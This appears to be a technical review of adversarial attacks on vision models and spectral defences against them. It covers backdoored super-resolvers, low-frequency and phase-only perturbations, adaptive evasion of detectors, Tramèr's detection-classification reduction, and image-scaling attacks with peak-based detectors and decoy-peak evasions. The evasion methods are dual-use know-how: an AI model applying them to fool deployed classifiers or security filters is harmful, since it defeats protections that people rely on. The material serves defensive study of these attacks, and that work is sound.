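Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, studied an attack built into a super-resolution model, which enlarges images and fills in detail. An attacker alters the model's weights so that its output looks normal but causes a classifier to mislabel it, for instance by labeling a warplane as a trailer truck. The detector must distinguish the outputs of altered and unaltered models, which is difficult because both add high-frequency detail by design.

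Their detector averages the power in each of 256 rings around the centre of the spectrum and passes the averages to XGBoost. They compared it with InputMFS and its phase version, InputPFS, on three super-resolution networks: the CNNs SRCNN and EDSR, and the transformer SwinIR. The accuracies below are for training and test images from the same network.

| Network | Ring averages | InputMFS | InputPFS |
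|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 84.5% | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| EDSR | 97.0% | 88.6% | 48.5% |
| SwinIR | 96.2% | 91.7% | 52.3% |

The 2021 detector is still competitive and was the best of the three on SRCNN. Reid and colleagues found that their own detector relied mainly on the highest frequencies for EDSR and SwinIR. They say ordinary attacks such as Carlini-Wagner mainly affect middle frequencies instead, citing Harder and colleagues and Yin and colleagues. But most of that contrast disappears if the indices in SpectralDefense mean what its formula implies, and Yin and colleagues found a flat spectrum for normally trained models.

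Reid and colleagues also tested the detectors on networks left out of the training data. When trained on the other two networks, the ring-average detector reached 96.6% accuracy on EDSR and 86.4% on SwinIR, but it labelled every attacked SRCNN image as clean. The altered EDSR and SwinIR models sharply raised the power at the highest frequencies, while the altered SRCNN lowered it at most of them, so a detector that had learned to look for extra power was unlikely to flag SRCNN's images. InputMFS reached 57.6% on the same images, only a little above chance. After Reid and colleagues added SRCNN images to the training set, their detector's accuracy on that network rose to 85.6%.

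## Attacks that control their own spectrum

The detectors in the previous section faced attackers who had no reason to control the spectra of their perturbations. An attacker who knows about spectral detectors can constrain the spectrum too. The attacks below are useful mainly as counterexamples. If a perturbation can fool a model without leaving a particular spectral feature, then checking for that feature is not a reliable way to detect attacks.

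Researchers have often shown that spectrum-controlled perturbations fool undefended models, and several times that they fool defended ones. They have tested these perturbations against spectral detectors much less often. Fooling a defended classifier does not show that a perturbation would also evade a detector, because classifiers and detectors respond to different properties of an image.

### Low-frequency perturbations

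In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) let an attack change only the lowest frequencies of the DCT, computed over the whole image instead of 8×8 blocks. If D with indices j and k is the perturbation's coefficient at one frequency and the image is N pixels wide, the constraint is

$$D_{jk} = 0 \quad \text{unless } j < rN \text{ and } k < rN$$

for some fraction r. In a 224-pixel image, r = 1/8 leaves 28×28 coefficients per colour channel, or one in 64. The finest wave among them completes about 14 cycles along each side.

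Guo and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet photographs under this constraint. The typical changes below are the square roots of their mean squared errors.

| Fraction r | Highest frequency along a side (cycles) | Coefficients available | Typical pixel change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no constraint) | 112 | 150,528 | 1.3/255 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 14 | 2,352 | 2.1/255 | 100% |
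| 1/16 | 7 | 588 | 3.2/255 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 3 | 147 | 3.2/255 | 56.0% |

An attacker can use only the lowest eighth of the frequency range and still fool the model on every image, with a perturbation about 60% larger. This refutes the claim that adversarial perturbations must contain high frequencies.

Low frequencies also helped attackers who could not see inside the model. The boundary attack uses only the label the model assigns, and searches by adding random noise. To reach a mean squared error of 0.001 on ResNet-50, it needed a median of 4,020 queries with ordinary noise and 1,128 with low-frequency noise. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial directions being denser among low frequencies. In a separate test, random noise changed the model's label most often at about r = 1/8 and least often when it covered the whole spectrum.

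The same attack defeated two defences that clean images before classification: JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction of each colour value to 3 bits. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either. The low-frequency version reduced the average error to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, with no information about which defence was in use. A filter that targets fine detail removes little of a low-frequency perturbation.

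The study tested no detector, and restricting a perturbation to low frequencies does not by itself guarantee a natural-looking spectrum. A perturbation that spreads its power evenly over frequencies up to a fraction r of the maximum has 1/r² times as much power per wave as one that covers the whole range. The photograph also has 1/r² times as much power at the edge of that band as at the top of the spectrum, so the percentage increase at the edge is the same as the full-range perturbation causes at the top. In the worked example, a change of ±8/255 that added 12% at 112 cycles would add 12% at 14 cycles if its band ended there.

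A detector that examined only the highest frequencies would miss this perturbation. One that examined the whole spectrum might detect it, but would have only 1/64 as many waves to average over, making the rise harder to distinguish from ordinary variation between photographs. At the 2.1/255 that the Carlini-Wagner attack actually needed, the rise would be under 1%.

### Low frequencies and adversarial training

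Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks work because they search a smaller space or because that space consists of low frequencies. They restricted BIM with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, to n×n of the 299×299 DCT coefficients, choosing the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band or a random selection. The low-frequency version was the most effective throughout, so the size of the search space cannot be the explanation.

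Sharma and colleagues attacked a normally trained network, an adversarially trained one, and the adversarially trained one behind each of the top four defences from a 2017 competition: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric distortions, and median smoothing. With n = 128 and a budget of 16/255, they found the defended models roughly as vulnerable as the undefended one. The denoiser, which had won the competition, gave the adversarially trained network no extra protection.

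Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences they tested had relied on perturbations being high-frequency. The evidence for this is good but covers only one group of defences. Maiya and colleagues trained ImageNet models with a different form of adversarial training and found better resistance across the whole spectrum, including low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the training of the defences they tested may have rarely sampled low-frequency perturbations, which would reconcile the two results.

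Restricting the attack to low frequencies made it less effective against normally trained models, and low-frequency perturbations did not transfer better between them. On CIFAR-10, the restriction weakened the attack even against an adversarially trained model. The success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32×32 coefficients to 46.4% with 16×16 and 26.5% with 4×4. Without any attack, the model misclassified 12.9% of images.

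The n = 128 attack is also "low frequency" only in a loose sense. Its finest waves have 43% of the highest possible frequency, or about 48 cycles across a 224-pixel image. Part of this range would fall in the second-highest band used by Shao, Ren and colleagues.

### Are low-frequency perturbations visible?

An attack that evades a detector has limited value if people will look at the images and easily notice the perturbation. Sharma and colleagues report that, at 16/255, unconstrained perturbations were imperceptible but their own were perceptible when n was 128 or less, although viewers would still recognise the subject of the photograph. Maiya and colleagues, by contrast, found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

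Both reports are probably right, because the perturbations differed in strength. Maiya and colleagues used 4/255 as the standard budget for these datasets, which allows a sixteenth of the power that Sharma and colleagues allowed. Their attack also takes signs at every step, which moves some of its power into high frequencies, where people are less likely to notice it. Sharma and colleagues removed any such high-frequency power by applying the frequency mask again after the attack had finished.

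Neither side has strong evidence about what viewers notice, because both show example pictures but neither ran a user study. Guo and colleagues also call their perturbations imperceptible, but in the query experiments this meant a mean squared error below 0.001, which corresponds to a typical change of 8/255. They mention a pattern of colour patches in the images that defeated the JPEG and bit-depth defences. According to Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, neither pixel norms nor standard image-quality scores are adequate for judging whether people can see a subtle perturbation, so agreeing on a budget would not settle whether viewers can see these ones.

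Some attacks limit how visible the perturbation is. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) describes earlier low-frequency attacks as significantly degrading image quality. Its attack scales the change to each DCT coefficient by a "just noticeable difference", an estimate of the smallest change people can see at that frequency. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) applies similar thresholds to universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker adds to any image.

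People generally tolerate larger changes at high frequencies, so a perturbation designed to be hard to see can put more power there. Photographs have the least power at those frequencies, so a spectral detector could find such a perturbation more easily than one with a flat spectrum.

### Matching the photograph's own spectrum

To hide from a detector, an attacker can use the photograph as the template. Let E be a smooth envelope of the image's power, with value E_k at DCT frequency k, and let D_k be the perturbation's coefficient there. A simple matching constraint is

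$$|D_k|^2 \le c\,E_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

with one small constant c for the whole spectrum. If the perturbation uses the full allowance and its signs are unrelated to the image's, average power rises by the factor 1 + c at every frequency. The spectrum keeps its shape, as it would if somebody had raised the photograph's contrast slightly.

In the worked example, the photograph's variance is 0.0625, so a matched perturbation with a typical change of 8/255 has c = 1.6%. A flat perturbation of the same size adds 12% at 112 cycles. A matched perturbation would also barely change the energy ratio in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*. At 16/255, FGSM quadrupled that ratio for the photograph of peppers, while a matched perturbation would raise it by about 5% for the example photograph.

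Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), an attack that controls its own spectrum. Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published it in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, then shapes it in the DCT domain so that its whole spectrum follows an envelope taken from the input image. Earlier frequency-based attacks mostly applied the same mask to every image.

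Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, everyday objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. In its announcement, the university reports that IFAP produced more natural-looking images than existing attacks, survived JPEG compression and blurring better, and fooled a wide range of architectures. It gives no figures for these results, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It also says that security filters can easily detect ordinary adversarial noise by its unusual frequencies, but it reports no test of IFAP against such a filter.

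To measure spectral similarity, Yoshida and Okuda introduced Freq_Cossim, which compares the shape of the noise's spectral profile with the image's. The name refers to cosine similarity, which for two profiles a and b is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

and equals 1 when one profile is a multiple of the other.

A perturbation can have a high cosine similarity to an image's spectrum and still be detectable, because the strongest frequencies dominate the calculation. Suppose the image's magnitude falls as 1/f from 1 to 112 cycles, and the perturbation's curve has the same shape up to 56 cycles but is five times higher above that. The cosine similarity is still 0.96. With a typical pixel change of 8/255, this perturbation would add about 9% to the image's power throughout the upper half of the range, making it as conspicuous as many of the unmatched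 perturbations discussed earlier. The Doshisha University paper does not give the exact profile behind Freq_Cossim, so its measure may be more sensitive to such differences than the one in this example.

Matching the spectrum of the whole image also does not match the spectrum of each region. A photograph of a tree against a clear sky has strong high frequencies in the branches and almost none in the sky. A perturbation that follows the photograph's overall spectrum but covers the whole picture will add tree-like texture to the sky. A detector that computes spectra for small blocks could find this texture, unless the attacker matches each block separately.

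MUFIA, an attack described in *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions* (2023), works on blocks from the start. It multiplies the DCT coefficients X_k in each block by adjustable weights q_k:

$$X_k' = q_k X_k$$

With blocks of 2×2 pixels, separate weights control each block's average brightness and its vertical and horizontal variation. A frequency that is absent from a block stays absent, so a clear sky stays clear. Larger weights on high frequencies have an effect like sharpening and smaller ones an effect like blurring, so a detector would have to distinguish the attack from ordinary editing. However, the attack can alter an image substantially, and many of the resulting images would fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation.

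### Changing only the phase

An attacker can also keep the magnitudes exactly as they are. Let F(u, v) be the image's DFT coefficient and shift its phase by an angle θ(u, v):

$$F'(u,v) = F(u,v)\,e^{i\theta(u,v)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad |F'(u,v)| = |F(u,v)|$$

The result is an image with real pixel values as long as θ(−u, −v) = −θ(u, v). Any detector that uses only the DFT magnitudes receives the same input before and after the attack, so it returns the same score. This holds for InputMFS and for detectors that average power over rings, however much data they train on.

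Shifting the phase of a photograph's Fourier coefficients F by θ changes its pixels, so it is still a perturbation, with coefficients D = F(e^{iθ} − 1). The attacked image has power |F|² + |D|² + 2|F||D| cos φ. A phase shift makes the last term equal to −|D|², which cancels the power that the perturbation adds and leaves the image's power spectrum unchanged. If every shift has the same size, |D| is also a constant multiple of |F|, so the perturbation's spectrum has the same shape as the photograph's. In the worked example, shifts of about 7 degrees at every frequency produce a typical pixel change of 8/255.

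Rounding and clipping undo a little of this. Saving an image in 8 bits rounds each pixel's value by up to half a brightness step, which adds about 0.015% to the example photograph's power at 112 cycles. Clipping affects only pixels that the attack would make darker than black or brighter than white. If clipping removed a change of 8/255 from one pixel in a hundred, scattered over the picture, it would add about 0.1% to the same power. The effect of clipping would be larger in photographs with large overexposed areas.

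Kim and colleagues showed that phase-only attacks fool classifiers. By the argument above, a detector based on whole-image magnitudes should flag the attacked images about as often as it flags their clean originals, so at a 1% false-alarm rate it would miss roughly 99% of them. This figure is a deduction, since Kim and colleagues did not run a detector, but only clipping and rounding could change it much.

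The argument does not cover detectors that use other information, such as the DCT magnitudes of small blocks or the spectra of a network's feature maps, both of which change under a global phase shift. Shah and colleagues' CNN detected standard attacks from the phases, so a detector that also used phases could catch such shifts. It would not stop an attacker who then constrained the phases too.

### Tests against detectors

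An adaptive attacker can choose any image within the budget and needs only one that the model misclassifies and the detector accepts. A detector that catches every known attack can therefore still miss every adaptive one. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten detectors made this the standard objection to detection results, and Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry raised it again in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

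One detector in the 2017 study looked for attacks in an image's later principal components. It is fairly closely related to spectral detectors, because in ordinary photographs these components are mostly high-frequency waves. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed it by limiting the variance of those components while computing the attack. An equivalent attack on a spectral detector would limit high-frequency power.

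Sometimes a different attack can defeat a detector without being adapted to it. The first stage of another detector, which used principal components of a network's inner layers, had reportedly caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner tried their own attack on MNIST, that stage caught 62%, with a 37% false-alarm rate. The complete detector flags an image if any stage does, and it flagged 92% of clean MNIST images.

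The most relevant adaptive tests come from Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. For a classifier f, a detector score g and a wrong label t chosen in advance, their attack looks for an image x′ with

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\qquad f(x') = t,\qquad g(x') < 0$$

where a negative score means that the detector accepts the image. Earlier attacks minimised a weighted sum of the two goals. Bryniarski and colleagues found that this often wastes the budget, because the search goes on improving one goal after reaching it while the other remains unmet. Their method works on one goal at a time, in a direction that disturbs the other as little as possible.

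They defeated four detectors, two of which use information similar to a spectrum. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) runs an image through two classifiers, one of which receives it only after a wavelet transform, and flags the image if their outputs differ too much. SPAM comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, and collects statistics on differences between neighbouring pixels. In an image N pixels wide, taking this difference multiplies the amplitude of a wave of u cycles by 2 sin(πu/N), so at 224 pixels it passes the finest waves about seven times as strongly as waves of 10 cycles.

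| Detector | Images | Best attack in the detector's own evaluation | New attack, ε ≈ 2.6/255 | New attack, ε ≈ 7.9/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SID | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% |
| SPAM | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | 100% |

The table gives the share of attacks that produced the chosen label and escaped detection. For the new attack, the detectors' false-alarm rate was 5%. Even when the detectors flagged half of all clean images, the new attack succeeded 76.6% of the time against SID and 54% against SPAM at the smaller budget. The attacks ran on a single graphics processor and took minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet.

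These results make it likely that spectral detectors would fail in the same way, but neither target computes a Fourier spectrum. Bryniarski and colleagues also rebuilt SPAM with a small neural network instead of the original ensemble of classifiers. Harder and colleagues list as an open question how SpectralDefense performs against an attacker who knows the detector, and few published tests seem to answer it. There is little reason to expect a Fourier detector to be harder to attack. The InputMFS score is a smooth function of the pixels almost everywhere, so an attacker can use gradients to lower it. A later section describes an adaptive test of a detector for image-scaling attacks.

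Images made by generative adversarial networks (GANs) provide a precedent for removing spectral fingerprints. Their spectra often had regular peaks or too much high-frequency power because of the way GANs enlarge small grids into full pictures. Researchers built detectors around these traces, and others then removed them by filtering the finished images or by training generators to produce natural spectra. The images remained convincing without the traces.

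A detector trained to ignore spectral differences can also fail when the attacker adapts. SpInShield, described in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026), detects manipulated video, which is a different task from detecting adversarial perturbations. Its score on test videos fell from 93.3% to 66.0% when an attacker with full access to the detector optimised a smooth adjustment to the magnitudes of each video's spectrum.

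### Tramèr's reduction and its limits

These tests break detectors one at a time. Tramèr's proof gives a reason to doubt a whole class of claims before anybody has designed an attack. Suppose a classifier with a built-in detector is robust at distance ε, meaning that it accepts and correctly labels a clean image x, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. We can build an ordinary classifier that labels an attacked image z, up to ε/2 away from x, as follows:

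1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, use the label it gives.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x. The detector accepts that image, so its label must be correct. Similarly, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

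Tramèr's comparison converts published miss and false-alarm rates into claims about classification. If the miss rate is m, the false-alarm rate is a and the classifier's ordinary error rate is e, then robust accuracy with detection is at least 1 − m − a − e. On CIFAR-10, InputMFS missed 7% of PGD attacks at a budget just under 8/255 and flagged 6% of clean images. If we assume an ordinary error rate of 10% for illustration, robust accuracy with detection would be at least 77%. If this held for every attack within the budget, it would imply a classifier with 77% robust accuracy at nearly 4/255.

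Tramèr gives about 79% as the best known result at 4/255 for models trained without extra data. An ordinary VGG-16 with a logistic regression attached would therefore nearly match the best adversarially trained networks. Harder and colleagues never claimed this, and their own results rule it out. A spectral detector that is robust at 8/255 would have to detect faint perturbations as well as those that reach the limit, but InputMFS missed 47% of DeepFool attacks, whose perturbations are usually small enough to fall within it.

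The reduction has several limits:

- The constructed classifier is impractically slow, since it has to search a huge set of images. A detector could therefore be robust without giving anybody a usable robust classifier. Tramèr doubts that slowness helps much, because the robustness of current classifiers seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing time.
- It shows that a claim is surprising, not that it is false. The construction also works in reverse, turning a robust classifier at ε/2 into a slow robust detector at ε, so detection is no harder than classification at half the distance.
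- It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch attack, the number of adjacent pixels changed, does not. An envelope computed separately from each image, as in IFAP, causes a similar problem, because the distance from x to z can differ from the distance from z to x.
- It cannot use a paper that reports only AUROC, since AUROC does not fix a miss rate and a false-alarm rate.

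Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a guaranteed detector had 37% at 8/255. So with current methods, being able to reject an image seems to do little more than double the perturbation a defence can tolerate.

### What evasion costs the attacker

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* argues that a detector is worthwhile if it makes attacks more visible, less successful or slower to compute. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could bring the detector's score close to the clean value, but says that doing so would probably require a larger budget or reduce the attack's success rate. It does not measure either effect.

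We can estimate the cost of spectrum matching from the earlier approximation, in which a perturbation raises the model's error by the sum of G_k D_k. Here G_k is the gradient at frequency k, and P_k is the photograph's power there. Compare a matched perturbation, with |D_k| proportional to √P_k, to the best unconstrained one with the same total power. The matched perturbation achieves the fraction

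$$\frac{\sum_k |G_k|\sqrt{P_k}}{\sqrt{\sum_k G_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k P_k}}$$

of the increase in error. This is the cosine similarity between the magnitudes of the gradient and those of the photograph. If the two have the same shape, matching costs nothing.

For a model whose gradient is equally strong at all frequencies and a photograph that follows the 1/f² law, the fraction is about 0.65, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 1.5 times as large to compensate. Changing only the phases requires a still larger perturbation, because a small phase shift moves each of the image's coefficients at right angles to itself, and only the part of the gradient in that direction helps. If the angles between the gradient and the coefficients are random, the fraction is multiplied by a further 2/π, and the perturbation must be about 2.4 times its original size.

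On Shah and colleagues' ImageNet photographs, a minimal-distortion attack changed a typical pixel by about 0.7 of a brightness step. Multiplying this by 2.4 gives 1.7 steps, which is still very faint. The estimate assumes the model is locally linear, so an actual attack could need a larger or smaller change. But Guo and colleagues measured an increase of a similar order when they restricted perturbations to low frequencies at r = 1/8, which made them about 1.6 times as large.

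Attackers should lose more by controlling their spectrum when a model depends mainly on frequencies where photographs have little energy, as many CIFAR-10 networks do. Sharma and colleagues found that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded less often under a tight frequency limit, although their target was adversarially trained. The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for small images and for attacks that must hide in a very narrow band.

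Some evidence from patch attacks also favours the defenders. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) presents ASD, which uses a wavelet transform to find suspicious regions in images given to an object detector. Its evaluation included three adaptive attacks. One used gradients through the entire defended system, another targeted the part that finds suspicious regions, and a third limited the contrast of the pattern because ASD looks for strong wavelet coefficients. Combined with adversarial training, ASD kept detection accuracy for the real objects high under all three, but the combination makes it hard to say how much of the protection came from the wavelets. An adversarial patch is also harder to make faint than a perturbation spread over every pixel, because it has to work from a small, fully altered part of the picture.

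These attacks can also require knowledge of the classifier and the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues gave their attacker complete access to both. In *CAA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) study attacks on unknown models and describe making such images pass as benign during detection as still an open problem, though they examine features inside a network, not the image's spectrum. Keeping a spectral detector secret may therefore delay an attacker, but it gives little protection against a phase-only attack, which only requires guessing that the detector uses magnitudes.

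## Image-scaling attacks and their predictable spectral peaks

An image-scaling attack alters a large image so that different content appears when software shrinks it. A person sees a sheep, for instance, but the model receives a wolf. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) first described the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing*. It leaves the attacker much less choice of frequencies than attacks on classifiers usually do, because many different perturbations can fool a classifier.

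The model correctly labels the wolf it receives. The attack exploits the software that resizes the images, so it works on any model that takes images of the same size, including one that resists ordinary adversarial perturbations.

### Why the software skips pixels

Many vision models accept only one image size, often 224×224 pixels, so software has to shrink larger images first. Let β be the old width divided by the new width. When an image shrinks from 896×896 to 224×224 pixels, β is 4, and each pixel of the small image stands for a 4×4 block of the large one. The simplest algorithm, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15.

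Bilinear and bicubic scaling take weighted averages, but often over a window whose width σ doesn't grow with the image. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) derived a limit on the share r of pixels that can affect the result. With the same ratio in both directions, it is

$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

In OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, the window width is 1 for nearest-neighbour scaling, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic. When an image is shrunk by a factor of 4 in each dimension (β = 4), these algorithms use at most 6%, 25% and 100% of its pixels, respectively. An attacker can reduce these shares by supplying a larger image. At β = 10, even bicubic scaling uses at most 16%.

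The attacker starts with a harmless image S and a target image T that the model should receive, then looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

$$\|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty \le \tau$$

where τ is a small tolerance. The solution changes the pixels that the software uses and leaves the rest alone. There is no perturbation budget, so a single pixel can go from black to white. The attacker must know the scaling algorithm and the target size, but libraries offer few options and test queries can reveal which one a system uses. When Quiring, Klein and colleagues asked 36 people what they saw in attack images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow, most of the hidden images went unnoticed at ratios above 5.

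### From a regular grid to regular peaks

Suppose the software copies every fourth pixel of an 896-pixel image, and let d(p, q) be the attacker's change to the pixel that ends up at position (p, q) of the small image. The DFT of the whole perturbation is then

$$D(u,v)=\sum_{p=0}^{223}\sum_{q=0}^{223} d(p,q)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(4pu+4qv)/896}=\sum_{p=0}^{223}\sum_{q=0}^{223} d(p,q)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(pu+qv)/224}$$

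Raising u or v by 224 adds a whole number of turns to the phase of every term, which leaves each term unchanged. The perturbation's spectrum therefore repeats every 224 coefficients, four times in each direction. If the grid starts at a different pixel, only the phases change.

The repeated pattern is the spectrum of d, the difference between the target and the pixels it replaces. Both come from photographs, so most of this difference is at low frequencies and each copy has a bright centre. The photograph's low frequencies hide the copy at zero frequency. The other copies fall at high frequencies, where a photograph has little power, so their centres appear as peaks.

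These peaks can be much larger than the traces in earlier sections. If the idealised photograph from the first section is enlarged to 896 pixels and the target is an unrelated image with the same contrast, the perturbation has about 450 times as much power as the photograph one coefficient away from the peak at 224 cycles, and about 4.5 times as much ten coefficients away. In the 224-pixel example, the coin-flip perturbation of ±8/255 added only 12% at the top of the frequency range.

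Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) give a general formula for the peaks in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. If software shrinks an image of m×n pixels to m′×n′, and (c_m, c_n) is the centre of the spectrum, where zero frequency is plotted, the peaks are at

$$(u,v) = (c_m + k_1 m',\; c_n + k_2 n'), \qquad |k_1| \le \frac{m}{2m'},\quad |k_2| \le \frac{n}{2n'}$$

for whole numbers k₁ and k₂. For an image that shrinks from 896×896 to 224×224 pixels, the calculation is:

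1. The limit on k₁ and k₂ is 896/448 = 2, so each runs from −2 to 2.
2. The centre is at index 448, which puts the peaks at indices 0, 224, 448, 672 and 896 in each direction.
3. Index 896 is just outside the array, which ends at 895, and represents the same wave as index 0. That leaves four positions in each direction, or 16 in all.
4. Every image has a peak at the centre, so a detector has 15 positions to check.

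Index 672 represents a wave of 224 cycles across the image, or one cycle every four pixels, which is the spacing of the changed pixels.

The formula also works for bilinear and bicubic scaling, where the attacker changes small groups of pixels on the same grid. When β is not a whole number, the grid spacing alternates, for example between two and three pixels, which adds weaker peaks but leaves the main ones in place. Below β = 2, the formula gives only the central peak, though attacks are also hard to hide at these ratios. In an example at β = 1.3, the altered picture was a visible mixture of the two images.

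### Counting peaks and predicting them

An earlier detector, one of three methods in *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), looks for peaks without using this theory. It computes the logarithm of the DFT magnitudes, keeps the part within a fixed radius of the centre, converts it to a black-and-white image and counts the bright spots. A clean photograph should have one spot, so the detector treats two or more as an attack.

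Of 1,000 clean images, 99.3% had a single spot in the spectrum, while 98.2% of 1,000 attacked images had more than one. Counting spots was 98.9% accurate on a second dataset, and a majority vote with the other two methods raised accuracy to 99.9%.

Quiring and colleagues tested the same rule on ImageNet photographs with a wide range of scaling ratios, and its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. They explain that clean photographs can have peaks too. In one of their examples, the evenly spaced bars of a radiator grille produce peaks just as an attack's evenly spaced pixel changes do. When they raised the required number of peaks until only about 1% of clean images exceeded it, accuracy improved to 76.7%, which implies the detector still missed about 45% of attacks.

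The original rule may have problems besides natural peaks. With 50% accuracy and a reported false-alarm rate of zero, it must have missed every attack. The fixed radius may be the reason. In a large image, the attack's nearest peaks are 224 coefficients from the centre, so a radius smaller than that would exclude them.

The formula helps because a radiator grille is unlikely to have peaks at exactly the predicted positions. Quiring and colleagues built two detectors on this formula. The first, peak spectrum, averages the magnitudes within five coefficients of each predicted position and ranks the result against the whole spectrum. The second, peak distance, divides the spectrum into one region per predicted peak, finds the brightest point in each, and measures its distance from the predicted position. Both detectors ignore the centre of the spectrum.

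### Results on known attacks

The static tests covered seven combinations of scaling algorithm and software library, each with 585 attacked and 585 clean ImageNet photographs. The researchers used half of the images to set a detection threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate and the other half to test it. They compared their frequency detectors with spatial detectors, which work directly on pixels. One spatial detector, the clean filter, replaces each pixel that the scaling software uses with a typical value from its neighbourhood, then measures how much the image changes. A patch version makes this comparison region by region.

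The table gives average accuracy for three kinds of attack. The first replaces the whole shrunken image with the target, the second blends the target in at 30% strength, and the third adds only a black box of 225 pixels, less than half a percent of the shrunken image. Such a box can serve as a backdoor, a pattern that a model learns during training to associate with a label the attacker chooses.

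| Detector | Whole image | 30% blend | Small box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance (frequency) | 100% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum (frequency) | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Clean filter (spatial) | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50% |
| Targeted patch filter (spatial) | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |

These are the best results for any spectral detector in this report, and they required no training on a particular model. But each test used only about 293 clean images, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%.

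Some clean images may also have peaks at the predicted positions. Quiring and colleagues adapted their derivation from a model of JPEG compression, whose 8×8 blocks can also leave a regular grid. In an 896-pixel image, JPEG peaks would be 112 coefficients apart, so every second one would coincide with a predicted attack peak. Such coincidences would be rare in the tests because the scaling ratios varied. An operator who receives many images exactly two, four or eight times the target size should measure the false-alarm rate separately on those images.

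Peak spectrum detected the small box with 89.8% accuracy, which at the reported false-alarm rate of 1.1% means it missed about 19% of attacks. Peak distance missed about 37%. In the worked example, a box that darkens its pixels by half the brightness range adds only about 0.6 times the photograph's own power at 224 cycles, compared with several hundred times when the attacker replaces the whole picture. A multicoloured box was harder to detect (78.8% accuracy), probably because it brightens some pixels and darkens others, and these changes partly cancel at the peaks.

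The threshold transferred almost perfectly between boxes of different shapes and colours because the peak positions depend only on the spacing of the changed pixels. Detectors trained on one kind of ordinary attack often transfer less well.

### When the attacker knows the detector

Quiring and colleagues then adapted the attack to each frequency detector. They multiplied the coefficients around every predicted peak position by a factor between 0 and 1 to evade the peak spectrum detector. For the peak distance detector, they left the real peaks unchanged and added decoy peaks at the corners of each region, with a magnitude of 1/75, 1/50 or 1/25 of the strongest coefficient in the spectrum.

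We can calculate miss rates from the accuracy the paper reports. When the spectral peaks are completely removed, accuracy is 33.37%, which equals the share of clean images in a set of 585 attacked and 293 clean ones. The detector must therefore have missed every attack. The paper suggests that a defender could invert the threshold and reach 66.63% accuracy, but on these numbers the inverted detector would flag every image.

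The miss rates below are for this test set, at the false-alarm rates from the static tests. Image quality is measured as the peak signal-to-noise ratio relative to the harmless original. In their 2020 paper, Quiring, Klein and colleagues counted an attack as failed below 15 decibels and considered values above 25 decibels a close match.

| Attack and countermeasure | Missed | Attack still works | Image quality |
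|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, none (peak spectrum) | 0.2% | 100% | 23.5 dB |
| Whole image, peaks cut to 20% | 55% | 84% | 18.0 dB |
| Whole image, peaks removed | 100% | 73% | 17.0 dB |
| Whole image, decoys at 1/75 | 57% | 99% | 19.4 dB |
| Whole image, decoys at 1/50 | 75% | 98% | 18.2 dB |
| Small box, none (peak spectrum) | 19% | 78% | 43.7 dB |
| Small box, peaks removed | 100% | 78% | 32.8 dB |
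| Small box, decoys at 1/75 | 100% | 83% | 22.8 dB |

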